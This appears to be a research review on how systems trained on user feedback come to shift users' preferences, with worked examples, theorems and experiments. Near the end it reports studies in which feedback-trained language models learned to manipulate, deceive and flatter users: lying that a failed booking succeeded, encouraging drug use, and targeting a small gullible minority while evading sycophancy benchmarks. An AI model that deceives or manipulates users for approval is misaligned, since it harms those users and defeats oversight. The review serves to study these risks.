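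*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) distinguishes the two cases by comparing the real system with one trained the same way in a hypothetical world where recommendations don't affect people's later preferences. If both systems would behave identically in every situation, any preference shift in the real world is a side effect. If they would behave differently in some situation, the real system "exploits" the fact that people can change.

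Training adjusts a system towards whatever behaviour scored well in the past, so neither case requires an intention. An assistant could learn to make the health-anxious user more anxious because conversations that did so received higher ratings, even if nothing in the assistant represents anxiety.

### A decision problem with changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues supply the no-AI baseline that the theory of performative prediction lacks. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system takes an action, the situation changes, and the system receives a reward. Their extension, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

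- S, the possible states of the outside world, such as which videos someone has already watched.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person. Each one is written θ.
- A, the actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to s′ and θ′. Influence enters here, because the person's next cognitive state can depend on what the system does.
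- R(s, a, s′; θ), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to an action and its result.

An ordinary decision process has only one reward function, so the best policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) is the one that collects the most reward. Here the same soothing answer might be worth 2 points to a user in January and 9 in June, and someone has to choose whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible choices. Recommenders that learn from clicks roughly follow the one called real-time reward, in which the person judges each moment as they are at that moment:

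U = the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) over the steps t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

H is the horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up the reward.

For the baseline, let π₀ be the policy of always doing nothing. A policy π influences the person if the person's cognitive states develop differently under it:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)

A training objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person's development. If even one optimal policy does not, there is no incentive in this sense, although training might still produce one that does.

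This definition deliberately covers some side effects. Suppose a developer rewards a system only for being unpredictable. The best policy picks actions at random, and random actions may well change people, though the change adds nothing to the score. Carroll and colleagues count this as an influence incentive, but Kasirzadeh and Evans would not count it as exploitation. An influence incentive therefore means that successful training will shift people's preferences, though the shift may not earn the reward.

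"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a system that always has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example concerns Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it stops, he goes back to his old self. Let each step be a day. Carroll and colleagues call the example mathematically identical to another one, for which they give these rewards:

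| | Left alone | Shown conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

On the first day of conspiracy theories, Bob still judges them by his original preferences, so the system loses 100 points. Every later day earns 100, because converted Bob is now the judge. The totals depend on the horizon:

| Horizon | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
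|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | −100 |
| 2 days | 20 | 0 |
| 3 days | 30 | 100 |
| 10 days | 100 | 800 |

From three days onwards, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Before his conversion, Bob would have scored the same ten days at −1,000.

Even if Bob's first reaction had been much worse than −100, conversion would only take longer to come out ahead. With a first-day penalty of 1,000 points, it would still produce a higher total score over 13 days or more. Carroll and colleagues consider letting original Bob raise his objection in proportion to the horizon. Converted Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and the two would keep escalating forever. Adding up the scores assumes that a point means the same to both of them, which nothing in the feedback establishes.

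Diana's example has the same numbers as Bob's, but the system is a personal trainer and she is lying tired on the couch. She doesn't want to be nudged to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges. Because the numbers are the same, real-time reward favours influence in both cases, and no formula based only on them could rate the influence as acceptable in one case and unacceptable in the other.

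Training can reward a system for influencing someone who doesn't welcome the influence, even after being changed by it. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a person originally gives 5 points per step for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, and after the change gives 25 and 20. The person prefers being left alone both before and after the change. Yet over ten steps, leaving them alone earns 50 points, while influencing them for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, because the changed person gives higher scores for both. Similarly, if anxious users were more grateful for any answer than calm users, an assistant trained this way would gain by making people anxious, even if neither anxious nor calm users wanted that.

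### Why a long enough horizon favours influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple class of problems. The person has two possible sets of preferences, and the system can reach a situation where one particular action switches them from the original set to the new one. There is no way back, nothing happens by chance, and the numbers of states and actions are finite. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless future. Their Theorem 1 says that if some policy π satisfies

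r̄(π, after the change) − max r̄(π′, without the change) > ε

for some ε above zero, where the maximum covers all policies π′ that never cause the change, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

The proof compares a one-time loss of reward with a recurring gain. It uses a policy that goes straight to the situation where influence is possible, causes the change, and then follows π. Getting there may lose a lot of reward, but it takes a fixed number of steps, so the loss doesn't affect the average over an infinite future. After the change, the policy gains more than ε per step on every policy that leaves the person unchanged, so its lead over h steps exceeds εh once h is large enough. Because the problem is finite, some horizon is long enough for it to have overtaken all of them.

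As a rule of thumb, influence pays once the horizon is longer than the one-off cost divided by the gain per step. In Bob's case, the first day brings −100 instead of the later 100, a cost of 200, and converted Bob is worth 90 points a day more than original Bob. The result is 200/90, or about 2.2 days, which is why conversion pays from the third. (Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the arithmetic is the same.)

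If the system can serve the original preferences just as well as the new ones, the condition about averages fails and the theorem gives no reason to expect influence. The theorem also counts distant rewards in full, whereas developers often discount them. With discounting, converting Bob increases total reward over an unlimited future only if each day counts for more than 55% as much as the day before. Finally, the theorem describes the best policies but doesn't establish that any particular training run would find one.

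### Why no horizon is safe

Shortening the horizon seems like the obvious remedy, and it works for Bob. It can also prevent a system from learning to influence people at all. If changing a taste takes a month of conversations, a system trained only on single conversations cannot carry out the whole plan during training, so it cannot learn it.

Clickbait is the opposite case. A misleading headline gets more clicks now, but it leaves the reader disillusioned, and later recommendations do worse. With a horizon of one step, the best policy is to serve clickbait to anyone who still trusts the site. With a longer horizon that includes the later losses, the best policy is to serve ordinary news. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Even then, a system trained on a fixed number of steps does best by serving clickbait at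 the last one, because training doesn't count the losses that follow.

The example also exposes a weakness in Kasirzadeh and Evans's test. If readers could not become disillusioned, the long-horizon system would serve clickbait all the time. It serves less because readers can change, so the test would count this restraint as exploitation too. The test detects whether a system's behaviour depends on people being changeable, but not whether the system changes them or avoids changing them.

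Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may lead training to reward a system for encouraging addictive habits, which take longer to form. The incentive for a single kind of influence can also appear and then disappear as the horizon lengthens. In an artificial example from Carroll and colleagues, the changed person's reward falls by a point at every step, and influence increases total reward only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

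Developers can also be wrong about how long their system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, always the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and never plans a sequence. The length of a session also depends on the videos that follow, so the data from each deployment show which choices worked well given the recommender's later choices. Retraining on these data improves the choices, and the next deployment's data reflect the improvement. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this process amounts to a standard reinforcement learning method, and that with accurate enough predictions it arrives at the same policy as planning over the whole session. The effective horizon is therefore the period covered by the measure the developer chose, here the session. Real recommenders may fall well short of this because their predictions are noisy and their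 audiences keep changing.

### Incentives that a new training method brings out

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners that are supposed to ignore the future really do. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by the system itself. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited training. Hidden incentives do no harm until a developer changes the training method in a way that reveals them.

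One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more immediately, but cooperating adds a full point to its reward at the next step. Cooperating is like using today's recommendation to make a user easier to serve tomorrow. Krueger and his co-authors set the agent to count only its current reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it has responded to an incentive that was meant to stay hidden.

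Ordinary versions of the algorithms almost always passed. Many agents failed once the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. Each learner still counted only its current reward, but selection happened after several steps, when learners that had cooperated were already benefiting. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

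Q-learning, a standard method, sometimes failed even without such selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Because it mostly repeated its last action, it usually got a reward of 0 when it cooperated and −0.5 when it defected. Defecting therefore didn't look better in its data, even though it gave a higher reward whichever action the agent had taken last.

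The researchers tried to remedy this with "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its investment. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels, though it still occurred up to 20% of the time with small populations and very frequent selection.

Context swapping did not work well on a simulated news site where users grew more interested in whatever kind of article the site put at the top, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training made the site's predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners could not find the incentive to change users' interests.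 The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the result is evidence about training methods, not about readers. It shows that two developers can use the same measure of success and end up with systems that change people to different degrees.

### Influencing only the people for whom it pays

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that could treat people differently. It recommended 30 posts to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and earned a point for every click. A "strong left" user, for instance, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Showing users a post from the opposing side made them more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule, in simplified form, on studies suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social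 media can polarise people.

The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on but which made left-wing posts more attractive. In the second half it showed left-wing posts to the user, who had by then become more left-wing. It used the same strategy in reverse with right-wing users. The simulation did not allow centrists to be polarised, and the recommender showed them posts they already liked. The strategy also appeared with new users whose starting preferences had not occurred in training.

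Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering" and distinguish it from tampering with the reward function, because the recommender changes what the user wants rather than how clicks are converted into reward.

They also tried a much cruder policy, which recommended posts at random for the first third of the session and then recommended only posts from the most successful source. It earned a similar reward, and they conclude that the recommender could have done about as well in safer ways. That conclusion is less well supported than the main result, because about a third of the crude policy's random posts would have come from the opposing side, so it polarised people too. A policy that avoided such posts altogether would have been a better comparison.

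This recommender received only counts of recommendations and clicks, with no political categories for its users. It learned to sort people because sorting identified whom to polarise and in which direction. The polarised users then fitted their category better.

We can use Bob's numbers to work out how much sorting matters. Suppose some users of a site are like Bob, while the others never convert and give −100 every time they see a conspiracy theory. Over ten days, leaving a user alone earns 100 points, showing conspiracy theories to someone like Bob earns 800, and showing them to a resistant user earns −1,000.

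| What the system can do | Share of users like Bob above which influence pays |
|---|---|
| Treat everyone the same for ten days | 61% |
| Try conspiracy theories on everyone for two days, then stop with those who still object | 24% |
| Identify users like Bob from their profiles beforehand | Any share above zero |

A system that can't tell people apart is therefore restrained, because influence that works on a few users loses too much reward with the rest. Classification removes this restraint. If 2% of users are like Bob, a system with good profiles gains by changing what that 2% want and leaving everyone else alone, and a developer who looks at the typical user will see nothing unusual. A category can help with this targeting even if it doesn't describe susceptibility. "Anxious about health" would work if anxious people were easier to make dependent on reassurance. Later experiments with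 trained language models have tested whether such targeting emerges in conversation.

### Do real systems look far enough ahead?

All of this concerns optimal policies, and it may matter little if nobody trains real systems to maximize reward over a long enough period. In the usual form of RLHF, a reward model scores one reply at a time. This training gives no credit for higher ratings a user might give six months later, so it can't directly teach an assistant to make the user anxious in order to get those ratings.

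Training on single replies can still reward influence. The rater judges an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have swayed them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why RLHF can produce sycophantic and deceptive answers. Recommender systems are also trained for longer-term results than these chat assistants. Carroll and colleagues cite a large short-video service whose developers used reinforcement learning to make users return more reliably.

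Developers have since begun to train language models over longer interactions too. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) lists several projects from 2025 and 2026 that train assistants through whole conversations with simulated users. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), the reward comes only at the end and depends on how the conversation turns out, so an early remark can be rewarded for its effects many turns later. A model can therefore learn forms of influence that take several turns, such as winning someone's trust and then using it.

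Whether training rewards such influence depends on what the reward measures. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an agent in conversations with a simulated user and rewards it for completing a task, so changing what the user wants would help only if it made the task easier to complete. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* builds simulated users that rate the assistant after every turn from their own point of view. If a developer trained an assistant on the sum of those ratings, the objective would be very close to real-time reward, which favours converting Bob.

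Some proposals would tie the reward even more closely to the user. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a plan for a neural network to calculate an agent's reward from its interactions with both the user and the environment, so that users could guide what the agent pursues. An agent trained this way might be able to increase its reward by changing the user.

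Simulated users limit what an assistant can learn. In *MIMESIS* the simulator stays fixed while the agent trains, so the agent can discover only forms of influence that the simulator responds to. If simulated people never become dependent on reassurance, training with them can't reward an assistant for making them dependent. For changes that happen within a conversation, the doubt about whether training horizons are long enough is now much weaker. For a taste that takes months to develop, like the health-anxious user's, the doubt still applies to assistants trained only on single replies or simulated conversations, but not to a system that its developer keeps retraining on long-term measures such as retention.

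## What happens over many rounds of training on changed preferences?

Repeated retraining can change what people want even if each round rewards the system only for fitting the feedback people gave after the last one. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish an "individual" feedback loop, where a system's decisions change people, from an "ML model" feedback loop, where those decisions change the data for later training. Wei and colleagues combine the two loops and ask where the model and its users end up. One possibility is lock-in, where the system and people's preferences keep each other fixed, so further feedback no longer corrects either.

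### The co-evolution model

Wei and colleagues describe the generative model by p(x), the share of its output that consists of item x. They describe all users together by a single list of numbers, w, with one number for how much people like each feature an item can have. People's liking for x is r(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) lists the features of x and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Each round has three steps.

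1. The model produces K items and a user picks one. The probability of picking x is e^(τr(x)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all K items. The number τ is the "sharpness" of choice, and a high τ means that people nearly always pick what they like best. With K = 2 and τ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

2. The developer retrains the model on the picks, possibly mixed with reference data, a fixed collection from outside the loop such as real photographs:

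p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η p_t(x) H_t(x)

Here η is the fraction of the training data that comes from users' picks, and p_ref(x) is the share of x in the reference data. H_t(x) is the factor by which selection multiplies the share of x, so it is above 1 when people pick x more often than the model produces it.

3. People's preferences drift towards the average features of the new model's output, written φ̄:

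w_{t+1} = (1 − β) w_t + β φ̄(p_{t+1})

The drift rate β lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an assistant writes only long and short answers, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). At first 60% of its answers are long, and people like both kinds equally, so w = (0.5, 0.5). Let K = 2, τ = 1 and β = 0.5, with no reference data.

In the first round, people have no reason to favour either sort, so 60% of their picks are long because 60% of the answers are. Retraining therefore leaves the model unchanged, but people's preferences move halfway towards the model's output, to (0.55, 0.45).

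In the second round, a user sees two long answers 36% of the time and one of each 48% of the time. The model's initial skew toward long answers has made people prefer them slightly, so people offered one of each now pick the long one with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or 52.5%. This preference increases the skew, bringing the share of long answers to 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.525, or about 0.612.

| Round | Share of long answers | Preference for long answers |
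|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.581 |
| 3 | 0.631 | 0.606 |
| 5 | 0.685 | 0.658 |
| 10 | 0.877 | 0.838 |
| 15 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

If preferences had stayed at (0.5, 0.5), the share of long answers would have stayed at 60% forever.

Drifting preferences can also reverse the outcome. Suppose people start out slightly preferring short answers, with a preference of 0.52 for short and 0.48 for long. If preferences were fixed, short answers would gradually take over, because retraining on people's picks favours whatever they like best. With a drift rate of 0.5, the share of long answers dips to 59.5% in the first round, but people's preference for them rises to 0.538, and long answers then gain in every round. People end up preferring long answers, and their feedback supports the result. If preferences drifted slowly enough, short answers would still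 take over.

### Collapse without outside data

The first main result covers training on users' picks alone (η = 1). Wei and colleagues prove that the system can end with the model producing only one item and people's preferences exactly matching that item's features. Any item can fill this role, and which one does depends on where the system starts. If one item already has a large enough share of the output, and preferences are close enough to its features, the shares of all other items shrink geometrically towards zero. The proof relies on each round of picking reducing the odds of a less-liked item against a better-liked one by at least a fixed factor. Larger choice sets make the other items' shares shrink faster.

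For the two sorts of answer, "large enough" means that long answers must make up more than about 95% of the output from the start for the theorem to guarantee that they win. The worked example starts far below that share and collapses anyway. With only two items, it is enough for the model and its users to lean the same way, because each then keeps strengthening the other's lean.

The theorem also requires the winning item to differ from every other item in some feature that people care about. If two items have identical features, people's picks don't favor either one, and the model can go on producing both. So the loop removes variety only in the features that people base their choices on.

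### Reference data as a stabiliser

The second main result is that enough reference data leads to a single stable outcome, whatever the model and its users were like at the start. The proof resembles that of the retraining theorem for predictions. The reference data bring different starting states closer together. Selection and drifting preferences can push them apart, but the reference data have the larger effect if η is small enough.

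The condition is η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where η is the share of training data that comes from users' picks. With τ as the sharpness, L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) measures how strongly the retrained model depends on the old one, and L_w = 2τe^(4τ) measures how strongly it depends on preferences. When τ = 1, L_p + 2L_w is about 357, so users' picks must supply less than about 0.28% of the training data.

No developer would find that useful, but the bound is a worst case. The equations can be solved directly for the case of long and short answers, with reference data split evenly between them. Above 20% reference data, an even split is the only possible outcome. At 10%, about 87% of the model's answers end up being whichever type had the early lead, so too little reference data weakens lock-in but doesn't prevent it.

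The single outcome depends on what the reference data contain. Since preferences end up matching the model's output, whoever chooses these data also influences what people come to want. Wei and colleagues treat the choice of data as a design tool and give an algorithm that finds the cheapest mixture that keeps chosen kinds of content above a minimum share.

The data must also come from outside the loop, which is becoming harder to ensure. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) points out that people reuse machine-written phrases whether or not anyone retrains a model, and that these phrases then enter later training data. It cites an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. New human writing may therefore already reflect the preferences a developer hopes to correct with it.

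### Experiments with image and text generators

Wei and colleagues tested the theory on real generators with simulated users. In each round of the main experiment, an image model produced 10,000 pictures of ten kinds of object. The researchers used a formula to pick 5,000 of them based on the users' supposed preferences, then retrained the model on those.

When the simulated users initially wanted only airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially wanted cats, cats came to dominate instead. An image model with a different design reached 58–59% airplanes after ten rounds in each of three runs. With the text model GPT-2 and four news topics, the share of sports stories passed 90% within ten rounds.

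Mixing real images into the training data prevented this. When real images made up 90% of the data, evenly divided among the ten kinds, the output stayed close to even whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. When real images made up half, airplanes levelled off at around 50% of the output.

The researchers also tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more each, although users wanted airplanes. Their algorithm filled a third of the training data with reference images, nearly all of these four kinds, and each kind ended up between 8.4% and 11.3%. An even mixture of reference images failed to protect the four kinds when it made up half of the data. It succeeded at 80%, but cost about 50% more than the designed mixture under the researchers' assumed prices. With GPT-2, a designed mixture led to 14% world news, just short of the 15% target.

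These experiments are good evidence that users' picks can take over a real generator's output even though training is imperfect, but much weaker evidence about changing preferences, because the drift rate was only 0.01. After 20 rounds, users' liking for airplanes was still at least 82% as strong as at the start, so nearly the same collapse would have happened with fixed preferences. A higher drift rate of 0.3 slowed the collapse, because users first drifted towards output that was still mixed. The simulated users were also extremely choosy. With the sharpness set to 5, they were about 148 times as likely to pick an airplane as any one picture of something else. With a sharpness of 1, the output stayed close to balanced.

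The theorem doesn't cover the stable outcome either. At a sharpness of 5, it applies only if users picked fewer than one in ten billion of the examples, and the experiment used one in ten.

### Earlier models of recommender systems

Researchers had modelled similar spirals in recommender systems for years. A recommender chooses from a catalogue, so a film that nobody has watched for a year is still available. But if a generative model stops producing short answers, people can't pick them, and retraining on picks alone can't bring them back.

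*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models one user whose interest in an item rises after a click and falls after the user ignores it. The paper proves that under mild conditions, interest in an item that the system keeps showing eventually becomes extreme in one direction or the other. In a simulation with 100 items, a recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly drove them to extremes faster than recommenders that had to learn them by trial and error. Recommending items at random was slowest, but still did not keep interests stable. Adding a little random noise to the accurate recommender sped this up further, because it helped the recommender find items that the user could quickly become hooked on. More noise slowed the process, and constantly adding new items could stop it.

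Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, add a system that learns features of users and items. They assume that people feel slightly more strongly than the system predicts. If it predicts a 70% chance that someone will like a video, the true chance is a little higher, and if it predicts 30%, the true chance is a little lower. The system keeps correcting its estimate, but each correction is slightly too small. Under this assumption, the only equilibrium is complete indifference to every item, and even the slightest preference moves the system away from it, so retraining never settles on a stable model.

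The same researchers ran an experiment at Facebook on people for whom borderline nudity had made up more than 25% of recommended videos for a week. For about 37,000 of them, the system greatly reduced the scores of such videos for three weeks. Their interaction with content rose by up to 2% compared with a similar group. Kalimeris and colleagues take this as evidence that the loop had harmed users' experience. It is not evidence that users' preferences had changed, because people who had come to want more of these videos would probably have interacted less once the videos became rare.

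*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models people as moving towards items they like and away from items they dislike. A person's preferences, p, and an item, q, are arrows of length 1, and the person's liking for the item is the dot product p · q, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation, p becomes p + s(p · q)q, rescaled to length 1, where s sets how strongly people respond. If someone's liking for a podcast starts at 0.5 and s is 0.1, it rises to 0.97 after 20 recommended episodes.

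In this model, a recommender that knows almost nothing about the user can get excellent ratings just by finding something the person likes slightly and recommending it repeatedly. Those ratings are weak evidence that it found the right thing. Dean and Morgenstern also show that recommending a carefully weighted random mix of items can leave preferences roughly unchanged.

### What the models assume

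All of these models build in some form of self-reinforcement, and their results depend on it. Jiang and colleagues show how much in an appendix. Suppose a person's interest in an item follows the rule

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

With k = 0.1 and b = 1, an interest that starts at zero grows without limit. With k = −0.1 and the same b, it settles at 10 from any starting point. A negative k could represent boredom, since another exposure adds less when people are already more interested. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, and note that their model leaves this out.

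In the co-evolution model, people always drift towards whatever the AI produces, even if they dislike it, and nothing pulls them back towards their original tastes. Wei and colleagues sketch versions in which people respond less to output that is far from what they want but still drift towards it.

People also find content without recommendations. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West) notes that in automated audits, programs that blindly follow recommendations arrive at increasingly partisan or conspiratorial content. But studies of real users find that people mostly reach extreme content in other ways, such as from other websites. A model in which the system supplies everything people see will therefore tend to overstate the system's influence.

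### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to the beliefs and values of a whole population. In their mathematical model, many users try to estimate the same unknown quantity, each from their own noisy observations. They tell an AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Users treat this report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI, so they count their own opinions twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

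Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. With N − 1 users, the group is certain to miss the truth permanently if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4. Each round trip between the users and the AI multiplies the confidence carried over from earlier rounds by four, while people's own observations add to it only at a steady rate, so errors from the first few rounds outweigh everything people learn later. With both weights at 0.05, the left side is 0.25, so old opinions fade and the group finds the truth.

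Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people, giving them opinions from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", which was the same language model with access to all their opinions. On all four topics, their opinions started spread out and converged near one end of the scale. The set-up made convergence likely, because the simulated people were told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence about the topics.

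The evidence from real chats is mixed. The researchers analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through a third-party website over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages. This variety fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo.

If new versions are trained on data from people whom earlier versions have influenced, variety should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, this happened at all three updates with data. In an analysis of the most active 1% of users, the results on all six measures were in the predicted direction, but only two were statistically significant.

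These turning points are compatible with a feedback loop. But a new version also answers differently, which could change what people type next without changing what they value. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call for randomised trials.

### If each group has its own loop

Wei and colleagues give equations for several groups of users who share one model, but leave open whether the groups' preferences would converge. The equations imply that they would if all groups drift at the same rate, β. Every group moves towards the same output, so each round multiplies the difference between any two groups' preferences by 1 − β.

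Sorting people could reverse this. The calculation below is an extrapolation, because it applies the equations for a single population to each group separately. Suppose one group slightly prefers long answers, at (0.55, 0.45), and an equally large group slightly prefers short ones, at (0.45, 0.55). The assistant starts with an even mixture, and the other numbers are the same as in the first example.

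| | Preference for long answers at the start | After 20 rounds, one shared model | After 20 rounds, one model per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Second group | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The difference between the groups disappears when they share a model, because their opposite choices cancel out. With separate models, each group's slight initial preference grows over repeated rounds of training, until a classification that barely described anyone at the start predicts nearly everyone's taste.

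The closest case in the literature is what Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". If a recommender keeps giving each person the available item closest to their taste, the tastes of people who get the same item converge on it. People within each cluster become more alike, while the clusters stay apart. However, the clusters come from the catalogue and the starting tastes, and the recommender doesn't retrain on groups.

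Real systems probably lie somewhere between the two columns. Some personalised reward models change people's answers so little that their users nearly share one model. Written profiles could separate groups more, if they change the answers enough.

Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their formula suggests that it also makes lock-in harder. With a single user, N − 1 is 1, so lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to exceed 1, which means that either the user or the AI must trust the other's belief more than its own. That may be uncommon for facts about the world, but it is more plausible for a person's tastes, because an assistant has hardly any other source of information about them and may weight what the user says very heavily.

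Under the same equations, people whom the system has put in the wrong group also quickly come to fit it. With a drift rate of 0.5, only 3% of the original difference between such a person's preferences and the group's remains after five rounds.

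## Have systems trained on feedback been found to influence their users?

Most studies of this question examine only half of the loop. Some researchers train a model on feedback, usually from simulated users, and look at what it learns. Others expose real people to a feed or a chatbot and measure whether they change, but don't retrain the system on their reactions.

### Models trained for approval

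An early test of the first half came from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They wanted to know whether a language model would learn to manipulate people if its developer trained it on their approval. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their test situations. Then they repeated a cycle:

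1. The model talks to a large number of simulated users.
2. A second language model plays the users and rates the replies.
3. The researchers count especially good ratings as a thumbs-up and especially bad ones as a thumbs-down.
4. They train the model to make replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely, and start again.

The conversations covered four situations.

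| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Say that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
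| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The good experience that the simulated user had after trying it | Leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Models from Google's Gemma-2 family, including one about three times as large, learned it too.

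In the first therapy experiments, every simulated user rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Background information suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sensible advice. This also happened when the background information did not present the gameable users as gullible, so the model could tell the groups apart by other cues.

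This is the kind of targeting we would expect from influence incentives. However, the gameable users in the therapy chats approved of encouragement from the start, so the model didn't need to change what they wanted. The smoking example is closer to the loop, because the model steers users into an experience that improves their later ratings. But the researchers wrote that reaction into the simulation, and they call the set-up unrealistic. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, which might have taught the model slower forms of influence, but the training was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two steps.

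Ordinary safeguards did not work well. In the experiment with 2% gameable users, the trained model scored no worse than the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to nudge users away from booking instead.

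Williams and colleagues did not test real users. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because the problem can arise even if only a small minority of users can be gamed. That is a fair reply to doubts that most people rate answers this way, but it doesn't settle whether a real minority would leave enough ratings to learn from, given how rarely users of Meta's chatbot reacted to a reply. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions.

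### What real ratings reward

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked how far real people's ratings favour agreement. They used a language model to grade how strongly the answers in three sets of human choices agreed with the user.

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer agreed more | Chosen answer agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
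| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

In the remaining comparisons, both answers agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, which makes much of it harmless. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena voters may have picked the answer they liked best, as people also do when they rate an assistant they use. If so, feedback from an assistant's own users is more likely to teach it to flatter than feedback from annotators chosen to represent different values.

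*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of the HH-RLHF data, which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. The two findings are compatible because a feature can predict choices better than most others and still have a small effect on them.

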